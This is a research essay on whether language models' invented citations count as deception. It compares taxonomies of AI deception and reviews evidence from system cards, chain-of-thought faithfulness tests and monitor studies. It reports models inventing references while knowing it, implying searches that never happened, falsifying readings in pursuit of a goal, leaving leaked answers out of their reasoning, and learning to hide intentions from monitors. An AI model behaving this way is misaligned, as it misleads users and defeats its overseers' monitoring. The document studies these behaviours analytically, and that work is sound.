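A model that invents citations to fill a quota is harder to classify. If its only goal is to satisfy a program that counts the entries in the list, it would pad the list regardless of what anyone believed. If it is instead trying to satisfy a person who would reject invented entries, it can succeed only if that person thinks they are real, so causing that belief becomes a means to its goal. Both goals could produce the same list, so distinguishing them would require changing the situation, for instance by telling the model that someone will check every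 entry, and seeing whether the list changes.

The test depends on the agent's goals, and a language model's goals are uncertain. Training can produce behaviour that earned reward without making reward the goal, so a model may not pursue whatever its training rewarded. It may be better to infer a goal from the model's behaviour across many situations, though several goals may fit the same behaviour.

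A related problem is whether foreseeing that someone will form a false belief counts as intending it. The lawyer may know that the judge will assume he has read the case, but not particularly want her to. Some philosophers say that people *obliquely* intend the consequences they foresee and accept. A man who blows up a bus to kill his wife obliquely intends the deaths of the other passengers. Krstić has used this idea to defend the view that lying requires an intention to deceive. *Lying and oblique intention*, a reply to him, argues that he is wrong about both the examples and the notion of oblique intention. If foreseeing and accepting a false belief is not enough for intending it, a lawyer who merely foresees the judge's assumption misleads her without deceiving her. The same would be true of a model that predicted its reader's false belief but had no goal that the belief would serve.

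Someone who thinks language models cannot have beliefs or intentions will accept premise 2 immediately. But then the intentional account implies that no model could deceive anyone, so it cannot distinguish the doubting model from the pattern completer. Those cases look different enough to investigate, and a behavioural test at least makes that possible.

The table applies the definitions to all six cases, on the assumption that the pattern completer has no aims regarding its reader. It splits the lawyer's case in two, with one part for each thing he might deceive the judge about.

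| Case | Traditional definition | Carson's weaker condition | Chisholm and Feehan | Functional account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | No | No | Yes | No |
| Student | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pattern completer | No | No | Yes | Only if training favoured inventions because they misled |
| Quota filler | If it takes the sources to be absent and aims at the reader's belief | If it aims at the reader's belief | Yes | If it aims at the reader's belief, or training favoured inventions because they misled |
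| Doubting model | No, because it doubts the source without disbelieving in it | If it aims at the reader's belief | Yes | Same as the quota filler |
| Lawyer who trusts the chatbot, on whether the case exists | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same lawyer, on whether he read it | If he aims at the judge's belief | If he aims at the judge's belief | Yes | If he aims at the judge's belief |

The intentional account does not count the pattern completer's references as deception, and neither does the functional account if pretraining and benchmark scoring explain them. The two accounts differ on a model that has no aims of its own but learned to invent sources because its inventions fooled the people it learned from. Only Chisholm and Feehan's definition covers every case, and it does so by treating the scholar and the student alike.

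### Counterfeits without a counterfeiter

"Forgery" and "counterfeit" seem to imply a culprit even more strongly than "fabricated" does. As verbs, they usually do. It would be very odd to say that someone forged a signature by accident. The law may not take this for granted, since the US federal statute on false banknotes covers anyone who forges or counterfeits them "with intent to defraud", which would be redundant if the verbs already included that intent. (Statutes are often redundant, so this is weak evidence.)

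"Fabricated" and "counterfeit" can describe an object without implying that its maker intended to deceive. A shop assistant who finds a counterfeit note in the till knows that the central bank named on it did not issue it, but she need not know who printed it or why. The bank would refuse the note even if a film company had made it as a prop and never meant anyone to spend it.

A source is counterfeit when it appears to come from a court, journal or author that never produced it. This depends on the source's origin, so it holds whether a student or a language model wrote the citation.

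Resemblance alone doesn't make something counterfeit, since a cloud that looks like a face is not a counterfeit face. A model's fabricated references, however, look real because the model learned their form from real references. Similarly, some passion flowers have structures that look like butterfly eggs and deter butterflies whose larvae would eat the plant. It is natural to call these structures fake eggs, even though nobody made them with the intention to deceive.

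Unlike a counterfeit banknote, a counterfeit source may not exist as an object. When the Avianca lawyers first cited *Varghese*, they quoted a passage from it but had no copy of the opinion. ChatGPT wrote one later, and the lawyers filed it as the court's. Making a counterfeit and passing it on are separate acts, and a person can pass one on in good faith, as a shop assistant does when she unknowingly gives a customer a counterfeit note as change. The word "forgery" is best kept for cases with evidence that someone meant to pass the thing off as genuine. A footnote that a student invents to mislead a reader meets that standard, but a reference that a model produces only by completing a pattern does not, although both cite counterfeit sources.

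## Where taxonomies of AI deception place fabricated citations

Researchers who study AI deception mostly try to avoid the question of what a model intends. They define deception by an output's effect on the people who receive it, or by what the system gains from it. These definitions are easier to apply to a fabricated citation than one based on intent, but they differ on whether a confabulated source is deceptive.

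### Fabricated citations as behavioural deception

*AI deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2024) defines deception as systematically causing others to hold false beliefs to achieve "some outcome other than the truth". A clear case is CICERO, which Meta built to play the strategy game *Diplomacy*. Playing as France, it agreed with Germany to attack England and then promised to protect England, creating a false belief that helped it win.

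The definition is harder to apply to a confabulated citation. The preprint *AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) sets confabulations aside because they do not involve an AI systematically manipulating anyone. Yet it lists imitating text among the outcomes a system may pursue instead of the truth, and a model that completes a pattern with an invented reference is imitating text. The preprint also gives two versions of its definition, a looser one in which false beliefs arise "in the pursuit of" another outcome and a stricter one in which they are "a means to" it. Only the looser version covers confabulated citations, because a reader's false belief doesn't help the model imitate text. The stricter version fits CICERO better and is consistent with the preprint's exclusion of confabulations.

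Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *From Hallucination to Scheming* that they follow Park and colleagues' definition of deception, but they omit its clause about outcomes. They define deception as producing outputs that systematically cause or maintain false beliefs, whatever the reason. This definition includes fabricated citations, which are the paper's standard example of *behavioural deception*, in which misleading outputs are a side effect of training. In *strategic deception*, a model selects an output because misleading someone advances its objective.

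Shi and colleagues treat these as the two ends of a spectrum, because the same statement can come from either. Suppose a model tells a user that strong clinical evidence shows a supplement treats anxiety. It might be completing a familiar pattern, agreeing with the user because human raters rewarded agreement, or trying to keep the user engaged.

Their taxonomy has two more dimensions. One is the object of the deception, meaning what the output misrepresents, with seven categories that range from facts about the world to the model's own goals. The other is the mechanism, which can be fabrication, omission or *pragmatic distortion* (true statements that mislead through framing or emphasis). They also record whether the output misleads users, evaluators or developers. Citations belong to the category "attribution and provenance", which covers claims about where information comes from:

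| Mechanism | Behavioural deception | Strategic deception |
|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | Fabricated citations, invented quotes | Sources fabricated for credibility |
| Omission | Generated content that the model does not disclose as such | Origin of the content concealed to hide manipulation |
| Pragmatic distortion | Real citations out of context | Real sources used selectively |

The omission cells cover the claim to have consulted a source. If a user asks what a paper says and the model answers from memory, the user may assume the model looked at the paper.

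The classification of real citations is less convincing. Pragmatic distortion is supposed to involve technically true statements, but one of the paper's examples is an accurate quotation from a source that does not support the claim. Citing a source for a claim also means asserting that the source supports it, and here that assertion is false. The example is pragmatic distortion only if citing a source means asserting no more than that the source exists and the quoted words are accurate.

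### Few benchmarks cover attribution

Shi and colleagues used the taxonomy to classify 50 benchmarks. Three cover attribution, the fewest for any of the seven objects, compared with 21 for claims about the world. One checks medical citations from ChatGPT, one tests whether models can detect their own hallucinated references, and the third, CiteAudit, tests citation verification. Shi and colleagues code all three as tests of fabrication, behavioural deception and outputs that mislead users. None covers omission or pragmatic distortion in attribution.

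They found no systematic benchmark for strategic source fabrication, only incidental examples from studies of deception among several models. Their map of emerging strategic risks also has no entries for attribution under any of the three mechanisms. Nobody has looked for strategic fabrication systematically, so these gaps don't show that it is rare.

The count understates the research on ordinary fabricated citations. It leaves out audits such as Linardon's test of GPT-4o and predates the test of 26 models by Topaz's group. But those studies also measure how often models fabricate, so including them would add to the part of the taxonomy that already has benchmarks. To test for strategic fabrication, researchers have to find out why a model invented a source, which they can't tell from the citation alone.

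### A definition that requires a benefit

Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception: Risks, Dynamics, and Controls*, classify the same output differently. They draw on theories of animal signalling and call a signal deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The receiver's response brings the signaller an actual or potential benefit.
2. The response is rational, given what the receiver believes.
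3. That belief differs from the signaller's own.

The first condition resembles Skyrms's requirement that deceptive signals benefit the sender, though Chen and colleagues do not require harm to the receiver.

Taxonomies of AI deception use nonexistent citations as an example of something that is not deception. When a model produces plausible references because it has no access to real ones, they classify this as "an error, not a strategy".

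Some of their reasons are weak. They say that hallucination involves no direct interaction between signaller and receiver, but chatbots usually invent references in reply to a user. They also say that errors which happen to benefit the system do not recur reliably, but fabricated citations recurred very reliably in the test of 26 models. The third condition is also a problem, because a model with no view about whether a source exists has no belief that could differ from the reader's. Chen and colleagues wanted a definition that doesn't attribute intentions to models, but this one still attributes beliefs to them.

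The benefit condition is more useful. In an ordinary conversation, it is hard to see what a model gains when a reader believes an invented source is real. The conversation does not normally change the model's parameters, and a system that only completes patterns has no goal that the reader's belief could serve. The developer may gain a satisfied customer, but it did not send the signal. Chen and colleagues, however, mention continued use and positive evaluations as possible benefits to a system.

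Reward is a better candidate. It is a score that training uses to adjust the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Biologists measure a firefly's benefit by survival and offspring, whether or not she enjoys her meal. Reward can count as a benefit in a similar sense, even if the model neither wants it nor is better off for having it, because it makes the behaviour that earned it more common.

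Reward during training should therefore count as a benefit, but only when the receiver's false belief helped produce it. A high rating from a person fooled by an invented reference meets this condition. Pretraining does not, because it involves no readers. The main difficulty is finding out whether a given model's invented references come from pretraining or from such ratings.

Chen and colleagues suggest three signs that a hallucination has become deception. The model produces it more often when it benefits from doing so, keeps producing it in similar situations, and thereby changes what people believe and do. Confabulated citations can easily show the second and third signs, so telling deception from error depends mostly on the first. If a model invents just as many sources for readers who check them as for readers who don't, they are probably errors.

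The benefit definition and the functional account can still give different answers. Suppose human raters rewarded a model for invented references that fooled them, and the developer then released the model and never trained it again. The functional account still counts its invented references as deceptive, because their past success explains why the model produces them. The benefit definition counts them as deceptive only if the model can still gain something. The functional account gives the more sensible answer, since ending training doesn't change the citations or their effect on readers.

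### False sources as mimicry

Kopp, Korb and Mills (2018), in *Information-theoretic models of deception*, sort deceptions by what they do to the flow of information. They start from Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a channel, the highest rate at which it can carry information reliably:

C = W log₂(1 + S/N)

W is the channel's bandwidth, S is the signal strength and N is the noise strength. Kopp and colleagues distinguish four types of deception. In *degradation*, the deceiver lowers the channel's capacity by drowning the signal in noise or making it too faint to notice. In *denial*, the deceiver blocks the channel, which reduces W to zero. *Subversion* changes how the victim processes messages, as political spin does. *Corruption* replaces a real message with a false one that the victim cannot tell apart from it.

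A false source belongs to this last type, which covers any falsehood made to mimic a truth. "Mimicry" is a clearer name for it here, because a corrupted reference is something else. Mimicry succeeds to the extent that the false message looks like a real one to the victim. A wholly invented reference fits this type imperfectly, because it usually resembles real references in general rather than replacing a particular message.

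Fabricated citations can also degrade the channel by adding noise. A reader who believes an invented reference is deceived by mimicry, while one who knows that some references are invented still has to work out which ones are real. Kopp and colleagues describe similar effects from floods of false news, which can mislead people or merely confuse them, depending on how they process the messages.

They also ran a simulation in which 50 agents repeatedly chose whether to cooperate with or cheat one another. Agents that used mimicry replaced any cheating in their opponents' memories with cooperation. How well deceivers could establish themselves depended heavily on how much each deception reduced their own payoff. The simulation contained no citations and its deceivers benefited from deceiving others, so it has little bearing on confabulation. It is more relevant to people who invent sources deliberately,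 since language models have made that much easier.

Sorting deceptions this way does not settle what counts as a deception. Kopp and colleagues define deception as something that "aims" to create or maintain a false belief. They apply their scheme to animals and plants as well as people, so they presumably don't mean only conscious aims. Still, a fabricated reference from a model with no aim of any kind would have the effect of mimicry but would not be a deception under their definition.

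### The faulty thermometer and the honest misprint

If Shi and colleagues' definition of deception applied to instruments and books, it would cover a thermometer that always reads three degrees too high and a textbook with a misprinted drug dose that thousands of students read. Both systematically give people false beliefs, but it would be odd to say that either deceives anyone. Shi and colleagues limit the definition to language models, which excludes these cases but doesn't explain why a model's errors should count as deception when a thermometer's do not.

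One reply is that deception must be systematic. This requirement excludes a single slip, such as the scholar's misremembered title, but not the thermometer or the textbook, which mislead people repeatedly. It may also exclude the student who invents a single footnote, though he is the clearest deceiver among the six test cases.

A better reply appeals to selection, as the functional account does. Suppose a company makes bathroom scales with small random errors and keeps producing whichever design sells best. Customers prefer scales that show a lower weight, provided they believe the reading. After a few years, its scales read two kilos low, although nobody at the company planned it or noticed. The scales differ from the thermometer in that their error persisted because customers believed the readings. Training on human ratings could shape a language model's references in the same way.

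This reply separates the scales from the thermometer, but it groups the pattern completer with the thermometer. To accept it, Shi and colleagues would have to give up their standard example of behavioural deception, unless someone showed that training had favoured invented references because people believed them. They might prefer to keep the broad definition, since they call their aim operational, not philosophical. "Behavioural deception" would then mean little more than "systematically misleading output", though many readers will take it to mean more.

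*Domain-independent deception* defines deception by the effect of exposure rather than by the deceiver's intention. It counts manipulation as deception if it is designed to gain compliance and if exposing the manipulation or its goal would make compliance much less likely. The exposure test alone doesn't separate deception from error, because people would also stop relying on a faulty thermometer if they learned that it was wrong. The word "designed" excludes the thermometer, but deciding what counts as design in a trained model is about as hard as deciding what counts as intention.

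### Bullshit as indifference to truth

Several writers place fabricated citations between error and deception. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's definition of *bullshit* as speech produced with indifference to the truth. Lying is different because a liar has to keep track of the truth in order to hide it. Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater applied the term to ChatGPT in 2024, distinguishing "hard" bullshit, which is meant to mislead the audience about the speaker's motives, from "soft" bullshit, which involves only indifference.

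The term "soft bullshit" describes the pattern-completing model well, since the model would write the reference whether or not the source existed. The term also distinguishes the model from the scholar, who was trying to name a real paper.

The main objection to classing fabricated citations as bullshit is that the category also covers correct references. A model may reproduce the details of a famous paper by the same process that invents an obscure one, and if that process is indifferent to truth, both results are bullshit. Frankfurt allows that bullshit may happen to be true, but the label then describes how a model writes and does not distinguish false citations from correct ones. It is also doubtful that something unable to care about truth can be indifferent to it in the way a salesman can.

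Liang and colleagues try to make indifference measurable. They ask the model a multiple-choice question to obtain p, the probability it gives to a statement, and then record its explicit claim, y, as 1 if it says the statement is true and 0 if it says the statement is false. Their Bullshit Index is

BI = 1 − |r(p, y)|

where r is the correlation between the two. Suppose a model gives four references probabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.1 of being real:

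| References the model says are real | Correlation | Bullshit Index | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.8 | 0.99 | 0.01 | Sincere |
| 0.2 and 0.1 | −0.99 | 0.01 | Lying |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0 | 1 | Indifferent |

An honest mistake scores low on the index because the claim matches the belief, even though the belief is wrong. The index could therefore help separate honest mistakes from indifference.

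The index has two weaknesses when applied to citations. First, a model that lies about only some references can score the same as an indifferent one. The claims in the last row, for example, could come from a model that has a reason to misreport the references it rates at 0.8 and 0.1 but reports the other two sincerely. Second, if a model presents every reference as real, y never varies and the correlation is undefined. To use the index on citations, researchers would have to count something else as a negative claim, such as declining to give a reference.

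Liang and colleagues tested how training for immediate user satisfaction affected small language models that recommended products. When Llama-3-8b had no information about a feature the user wanted, it claimed the product had the feature in 20.9% of cases before the training and 84.5% after. When its information showed the feature was missing, false claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The Bullshit Index rose by 0.285. The model's internal estimates did not worsen nearly enough to explain the change, so the training seems to have weakened the connection between what the model represented as true and what it told users.

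This supports the idea that human ratings can reward convenient falsehoods, but it is indirect evidence about citations because nobody asked the models for sources. The models were also small and are now old. Their behaviour looks more like a salesman's bias towards "yes" than indifference, and that bias also lowers the correlation.

### Negligent falsehoods and careless speech

*Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021) proposes a standard that does not depend on what a model believes. It defines a *negligent falsehood* as a statement that AI systems of the time should have been able to recognise as unacceptably likely to be false. It reserves "lie" for a false statement strategically selected for the speaker's benefit with little or no regard for its truth, whether or not the speaker intends to deceive.

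A rule requiring AI systems to say only what they believe would be hard to apply, because it is unclear what a system believes. It could also backfire, because a system rewarded for saying something false could comply by coming to believe it. A standard based on truth avoids both problems. It suits citations especially well, since an evaluator can usually check whether a source exists.

Applying the standard requires knowing what comparable systems can do. Claude Opus 4.8 declined about half the prompts in the test of 26 models, so a model without web search can refuse to supply a doubtful reference. Inventing a reference is less excusable when the model can search for sources.

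The comparison with other systems is also the standard's main weakness. If every developer neglects the problem, a model that fabricates constantly may be no worse than its contemporaries. The words "should have been able to" allow evaluators to ask for more than current systems achieve, but someone has to decide how much more, and what risk of falsehood is unacceptable. The acceptable risk is presumably different for a court filing and a reading list. Evans and colleagues want the minimum standard to rise over time. They worry that whoever judges the truth of AI statements could make mistakes or come under political control, though this is less of a danger when checking whether a paper exists than when judging a disputed political claim.

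Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell introduced the term *careless speech* in 2024 for plausible, confident answers that contain inaccuracies, misleading references or biased information. They are mainly concerned with subtle errors that do little damage individually but gradually degrade shared knowledge. Corrupted references fit this description well, but a fabricated court case fits less well because it can do serious harm at once and the opposing side is likely to find it. The word "careless" also suits the company that provides the model better than the model itself, because the company can take precautions.

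### How the accounts classify the six cases

The table covers only the claim that the source exists. Shi et al. and Evans et al. wrote their definitions for AI, so the table's entries for people extend those definitions.

| Case | Shi and colleagues | Chen and colleagues | Kopp and colleagues | Bullshit | Negligent falsehood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scholar | Not deception, unless she does it regularly | Not deception, because she shares the reader's belief | Not deception, because she has no aim to mislead | No | Perhaps, because she could have looked it up |
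| Student | Strategic, if one footnote can be systematic | Deception, because he gains a better mark | Mimicry | No, because he is lying | Worse than negligent |
| Pattern completer | Behavioural | Error, unless fooling people pays | Mimicry in effect only | Soft | If comparable models could avoid it |
| Quota filler | Depends on why it padded the list | Deception if it gains from being believed | Mimicry if it aims at the user's belief | Probably, unless it knows the sources are invented | If comparable models could avoid it |
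| Doubting model | Depends on why it cited the source | Deception if it gains from being believed | Mimicry if it aims at the user's belief | If its doubt made no difference to what it wrote | Yes, because it had recognised the risk |
| Lawyer who trusts the chatbot | Not deception, unless he does it regularly | Not deception, because he shares the judge's belief | Not deception, because he has no aim to mislead | Only if he did not care whether the case existed | Yes, because he could have looked it up |

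Careless speech would cover the three models, or the companies that provide them, but not the three people.

Shi and colleagues disagree with Chen and colleagues about the pattern completer but would treat it similarly. Shi and colleagues recommend changing the training signals and improving calibration, so that the model's confidence matches its accuracy. Chen and colleagues recommend calibration and better data for hallucinations. Both recommend other measures for a model that fabricates strategically, such as limits on its objectives or adversarial tests. Better recall would not stop such a model, because it may already have the information that the source does not exist. The cause of a fabrication therefore matters more to a developer than whether to call it deception.

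In the channel-based scheme, the remedy depends on what has happened to the information. Looking up each reference protects a reader from mimicry, but it doesn't help much if databases list the counterfeits, so database operators also need to remove those entries.

Calling a model's references bullshit is mostly a warning to its users. If the model would have written the references whether or not they were real, finding that the first three exist gives little assurance about the fourth.

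The negligence standard is the easiest for a regulator or buyer to apply because it requires only the false citations and a comparison with similar systems, not evidence about the model's beliefs or aims. A developer trying to stop the fabrication still needs that evidence, because a model that cannot tell real sources from invented ones needs a different fix from one that can.

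## Evidence on whether a model knows that its source is invented

Shi and colleagues count an invented reference as strategic deception only if there is evidence that the model pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance that objective, and selects its output on that basis.

The quota filler, for example, would have to represent that the four invented entries will satisfy its user only if they pass as real, and write them for that reason.

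Shi and colleagues list four kinds of test for strategic deception:

- Researchers can change the incentives and see whether the model misleads more when misleading pays.
- They can read the model's reasoning for signs of a plan to deceive.
- They can check whether the model's later actions match its stated intentions.
- They can probe its internal activity for a difference between what it represents as true and what it outputs.

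### Doubt, absence and the aim to mislead

"The model knew the source was fake" can mean that the model had some signal that the source was doubtful, that it represented the source as nonexistent, or that it cited the source in order to mislead. Evidence of doubt is by far the easiest to get, but it does not establish either of the stronger claims.

A scholar who half-remembers a title has doubts about it without believing that the paper is nonexistent. A novelist who invents publications for a fictional professor knows that none of them exist, but isn't trying to mislead anyone. Someone can also mislead without believing that the source is nonexistent, as Michael does when he vouches for a bridge he knows nothing about.

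### Questioning a model about its own references

In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) borrowed a method from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and compare their answers to open questions. They asked six models for five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They labelled a title invented if a Bing search for the exact title found nothing. Four experts checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with at least 99 of the labels.

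The researchers then questioned each model about the titles it had generated. For the direct question, they asked ten times whether the paper existed and recorded the share of "yes" answers. For the indirect question, they asked in three separate sessions who wrote the paper, then had the model score how much the lists of authors overlapped. A model should name the same people each time if it has learned a paper's authors, and will probably name different people if it hasn't. For "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", one answer listed Mark Braverman and three co-authors, and another listed Ran Gelles and two entirely different co-authors.

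Both methods worked well on GPT-4, which had invented 46.8% of its titles. Agrawal and colleagues measured success by the chance that a randomly chosen real title scores higher than a randomly chosen invented one, which is 50% for guessing. That chance was 88.7% for the best direct question and 87.8% for the question about authors, and combining the methods raised it further. The methods were not effective on the smaller Llama 2 models or on GPT-3.

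GPT-4 therefore had some information indicating that many of its invented references were doubtful. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that hallucination is partly a problem of how models generate text, since the same model holds information that could reduce it. That seems right, but GPT-4 may not have had this information while it was writing. The questions gave it a complete title to judge, whereas no title existed when it began the reference, so it may have been able to recognise the invention only after finishing it.

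Inconsistent answers about a paper's authors are also poor evidence that the model represents the paper as nonexistent, because a model can represent a paper as real and still be unable to name its authors. In the test of 26 models by Topaz's group, nearly half of the references that led to real papers had a wrong author list.

Consistent answers can also make an invented source seem real. GPT-4 invented the title *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman as its authors in all three sessions. Hillier and Lieberman wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The questioning revealed no sign of doubt, and the invented title looks like an honest mistake about that book.

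These experiments used older models. Claude Opus 4.8, a newer one, declined about half the prompts that Topaz and colleagues gave it. This suggests that it acts on doubt, though it may have learned to decline such requests whatever the source. If it declined more often when the missing reference was a known fabrication than when it was real, that would be some evidence that its refusals depend on the particular source. Either way, its refusals don't show that models that answered the same prompts were lying, since those models may have lacked the signal or had it without using it.

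### What a look inside the model could add

Interpretability researchers try to read what a model represents from its internal activity, which is more direct than questioning it. Shi and colleagues cite work suggesting that a model can encode the right answer internally while giving a wrong one. They do not treat this as proof of strategic deception, because a model that misleads only as a side effect of training could show the same mismatch. They predict that a strategic deceiver would also represent what the recipient believes and what the model would gain from misrepresenting the facts, so researchers should look for these representations too. They acknowledge that the methods for doing so are still imperfect.

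If researchers found an internal feature that was active for familiar names and inactive for unfamiliar ones, it would help with questions about obscure people. But it could easily fail on citations, because fabricated references often use real authors. Such a feature might well be active for Chitturi and Raghunathan, the real co-authors credited with the invented RFM paper, but inactive for whoever wrote a real, little-known thesis.

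A feature that responds to the link between an author and a title would be more useful, because the model invented that link. Even then, an inactive feature would show only that the model doesn't recognise the combination. A model trained on only part of the literature probably won't recognise many real papers.

### Developers' reports of knowingly invented references

Developers can search a model's written reasoning for signs of deception. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a report on the model's capabilities and safety, contains an unusually direct example. A user asked for a scientific paper on how sugar affects the body, with several references in a standard academic format. In its reasoning, the model wrote "I'll invent credible scientific references from reputable journals and researchers". It also wrote that the statistics were made up and that a real report should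 use real sources. The finished paper listed more than 20 works, many of which did not exist, and gave the user no warning.

This is much stronger evidence than inconsistent answers about authors, because the plan to invent came before the references. But Anthropic reports that many of the works were not real, which implies that some were, so "invent" may have covered any reference the model wrote without looking it up. The reasoning shows a general plan to make references up, but not that the model represented each work as nonexistent.

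Anthropic found the case by having another model read Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning on 9,833 varied prompts. The second model flagged 0.31% of them, about 30, for knowingly presenting hallucinated or incorrect information. About 40% of the flagged cases of deception and hallucination were role-play, where the scenario required some dishonesty. That leaves fewer than 20 cases, and not all of those involved sources.

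The category also included answers that left out a doubt the model had written in its reasoning. One user asked for the episodes in the third season of the television series *See*. The model wrote in its reasoning that it did not have the titles and should be open about this, but its answer listed all eight episodes without a caveat, and all eight were correct. The model could recall the titles despite its written doubt, so a reader who took that doubt as an admission of fabrication would have been mistaken.

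OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) defines deception as an answer that misrepresents the model's reasoning or the actions it took. In conversations chosen to represent ordinary use, a monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged about 4.8% of responses from the older model o3 and 2.1% from gpt-5-thinking. Because these rates cover many kinds of deception, they can't be compared with Anthropic's 0.31%.

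OpenAI's monitor caught 84% of the deceptive responses in a separate set of test conversations, and 81% of the responses it flagged were deceptive. The 81% figure depends on how common deception is in the test set. If deception is rarer in ordinary conversations, a larger share of the flags there would be false alarms.

Gpt-5-thinking was more deceptive than o3 in only one of the categories OpenAI measured, where the model decided not to cite sources even though its instructions required it. OpenAI adds that in many of these cases there was no relevant source to cite. A model told to cite something when nothing suitable exists is in much the same position as the quota filler, and leaving the citation out is better for the reader than inventing one.

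In March 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.4 Thinking for a related behaviour that it had previously found in GPT-5.1 Thinking and calls "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations". The name suggests that the model used a calculator to get around a requirement to cite. This may be deceptive, but it differs from supplying false citations.

OpenAI's tests with broken tools are more relevant to invented sources. The researchers disabled a model's web browser, or made it return errors, and asked questions that required browsing. OpenAI classed 61% of o3's responses and 11% of gpt-5-thinking's as deceptive. The error message is part of the text the model is working from, so the model doesn't have to rely on memory to tell whether it has a source. If it then presents its answer as the result of a search, it falsely implies that it consulted a source.

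Even so, the model may only be completing a pattern, since a report of findings usually follows a search. OpenAI had rewarded gpt-5-thinking for admitting failure in similar tasks. The lower rate suggests that such training works but doesn't explain why o3 misled users.

### How much written reasoning proves

These reports are useful only to the extent that the reasoning reflects how the model reached its answer. Anthropic tested this on Claude 3.7 Sonnet with multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers many school and university subjects, and GPQA, which consists of difficult science questions. The researchers asked each question with and without a clue pointing to a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer when given the clue. The clue had probably caused the switch, so they counted how often the reasoning cited it as a reason for the answer.

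| Clue | Reasoning mentioned it, MMLU | Reasoning mentioned it, GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Someone suggests the answer | 67% | 55% |
| The model's own previous answer | 2% | 0% |
| A visual pattern marks the answer | 39% | 11% |
| The answer is in the question's metadata | 20% | 6% |
| Code for grading the question reveals the answer | 0% | 0% |
| The prompt offers an answer obtained by unauthorised access | 52% | 42% |
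| Average | 30% | 19% |

TechRepublic's *Which Two AI Models Are 'Unfaithful' at Least 25% of the Time* reports a similar result for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it used one. The rate for DeepSeek-R1 was 39%. Both models tended to write more when they left the hint out, so the length of the reasoning does not show that it is complete.

The row for grading code is the most relevant to invented sources because the model used the leaked answers and never mentioned them. If a model invented references because its user was unlikely to check, it might leave that out of its reasoning too. Monitoring the reasoning could therefore miss many cases, so a low rate of flags is weak evidence that strategic fabrication is rare. However, Anthropic stresses that leaving out a cause does not make a model deceptive.

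An explicit plan in a model's reasoning, such as "I'll invent credible scientific references," is better evidence that the model knows its source is invented than the absence of such a plan is that it doesn't know. The clue test measures how often a real cause is missing from the reasoning, but it doesn't measure how often the reasoning contains a false one. The television example shows that stated reasoning can also be wrong.

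A model's reasoning is incomplete but still worth reading, partly because some evidence suggests that models rarely disguise it on purpose. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.4 Thinking could deliberately control its reasoning only 0.3% of the time when that reasoning was 10,000 characters long. In an April 2026 addition to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI also reports that monitors with access to the reasoning are substantially more informative than those with access only to a model's actions and final answers.

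A model's written reasoning could become less useful as evidence if developers train against it. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers used a monitor of the reasoning in training, and models learned to hide their intentions while continuing to exploit the reward. A developer who penalised a model for writing "I'll invent references" might get a model that still invents them but no longer writes that it will.

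The monitor's verdict also depends on its instructions. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) describes a monitor that, before flagging anything, must check ten innocent explanations, including ordinary error, open fiction, an accidental mismatch between reasoning and answer, and a deception the model considered but abandoned. It also separates deception the model initiates from deception the user requests. If the evidence does not clearly favour deception, the monitor returns "none", which means only that the evidence is insufficient.

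Under these rules, Anthropic's role-play cases would probably count as fiction or as following instructions, and the television answer would not count as deception because it was correct. The sugar paper probably still would, since the user had not asked for fake references and the model carried out its plan to invent them. A monitor this strict produces fewer false positives, but it will miss deception that leaves little trace in the reasoning.

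### Changing what the model can gain

Changing the incentives gives evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes about itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, gave GPT-5 tasks in which it could falsify readings, sometimes with a strongly worded goal in its instructions. *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that, with a strong goal, the model's deception typically came from explicit reasoning that the goal overrode its usual policy of honesty. This nearly meets all the conditions set by Shi and colleagues, because the model's stated reason for a false report is an objective.

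When GPT-5 falsified readings without a strong goal, it often gave convoluted justifications. It once invented a "backup refrigerator" that was not in the task and reported a temperature for it. This looks more like an invented reference, which fills a gap with a plausible detail. GPT-5's false reports can thus look strategic in one condition and confabulated in another.

Researchers could run a similar test for citations by asking a model for ten references on a narrow topic and varying only whether the reader can look them up. In one prompt, the reader might have a university library account, and in the other, the reader might be at sea without an internet connection. Both prompts should include the same instruction to be accurate, because a warning that someone will check could make the model more careful. If the model invented more references for the reader at sea, how often it invented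 them would depend on the chance of being caught.

Shi and colleagues recommend checking that the model could have answered accurately. The researchers could do this by asking the model in a new session whether each of its invented titles exists, using the direct question from Agrawal's study. If it can't tell them from real ones, it is unlikely to have chosen them because it knew they were false. A positive result could still mean that the model had copied the habits of human writers, who also take more care when someone will check. And if the model recognised the prompts as a test, it might behave differently from how it does with real users.

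### Which of the test cases could become strategic

The easiest test case to connect with real examples is the doubting model, which writes that it can't verify a source and then cites it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes wrote doubts that it then left out of its answers. To count this as strategic, researchers would need evidence that it left them out because of what the user would believe. Such evidence might be reasoning that a caveat would make the user trust the answer less, together with a change in behaviour when the user's trust no longer mattered.

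The sugar paper is closest to the quota filler, but the user asked for only "several" references and received more than 20, so the number requested can't explain all the inventions. The word "credible" in the model's plan could mean references that will convince the user, which would be evidence of an aim to mislead, or just the kind of references a scientific paper has. Nothing else that Anthropic quotes from the reasoning mentions what the user would believe. The example is therefore better evidence that the model knew it was inventing references than that it was strategically deceiving the user.

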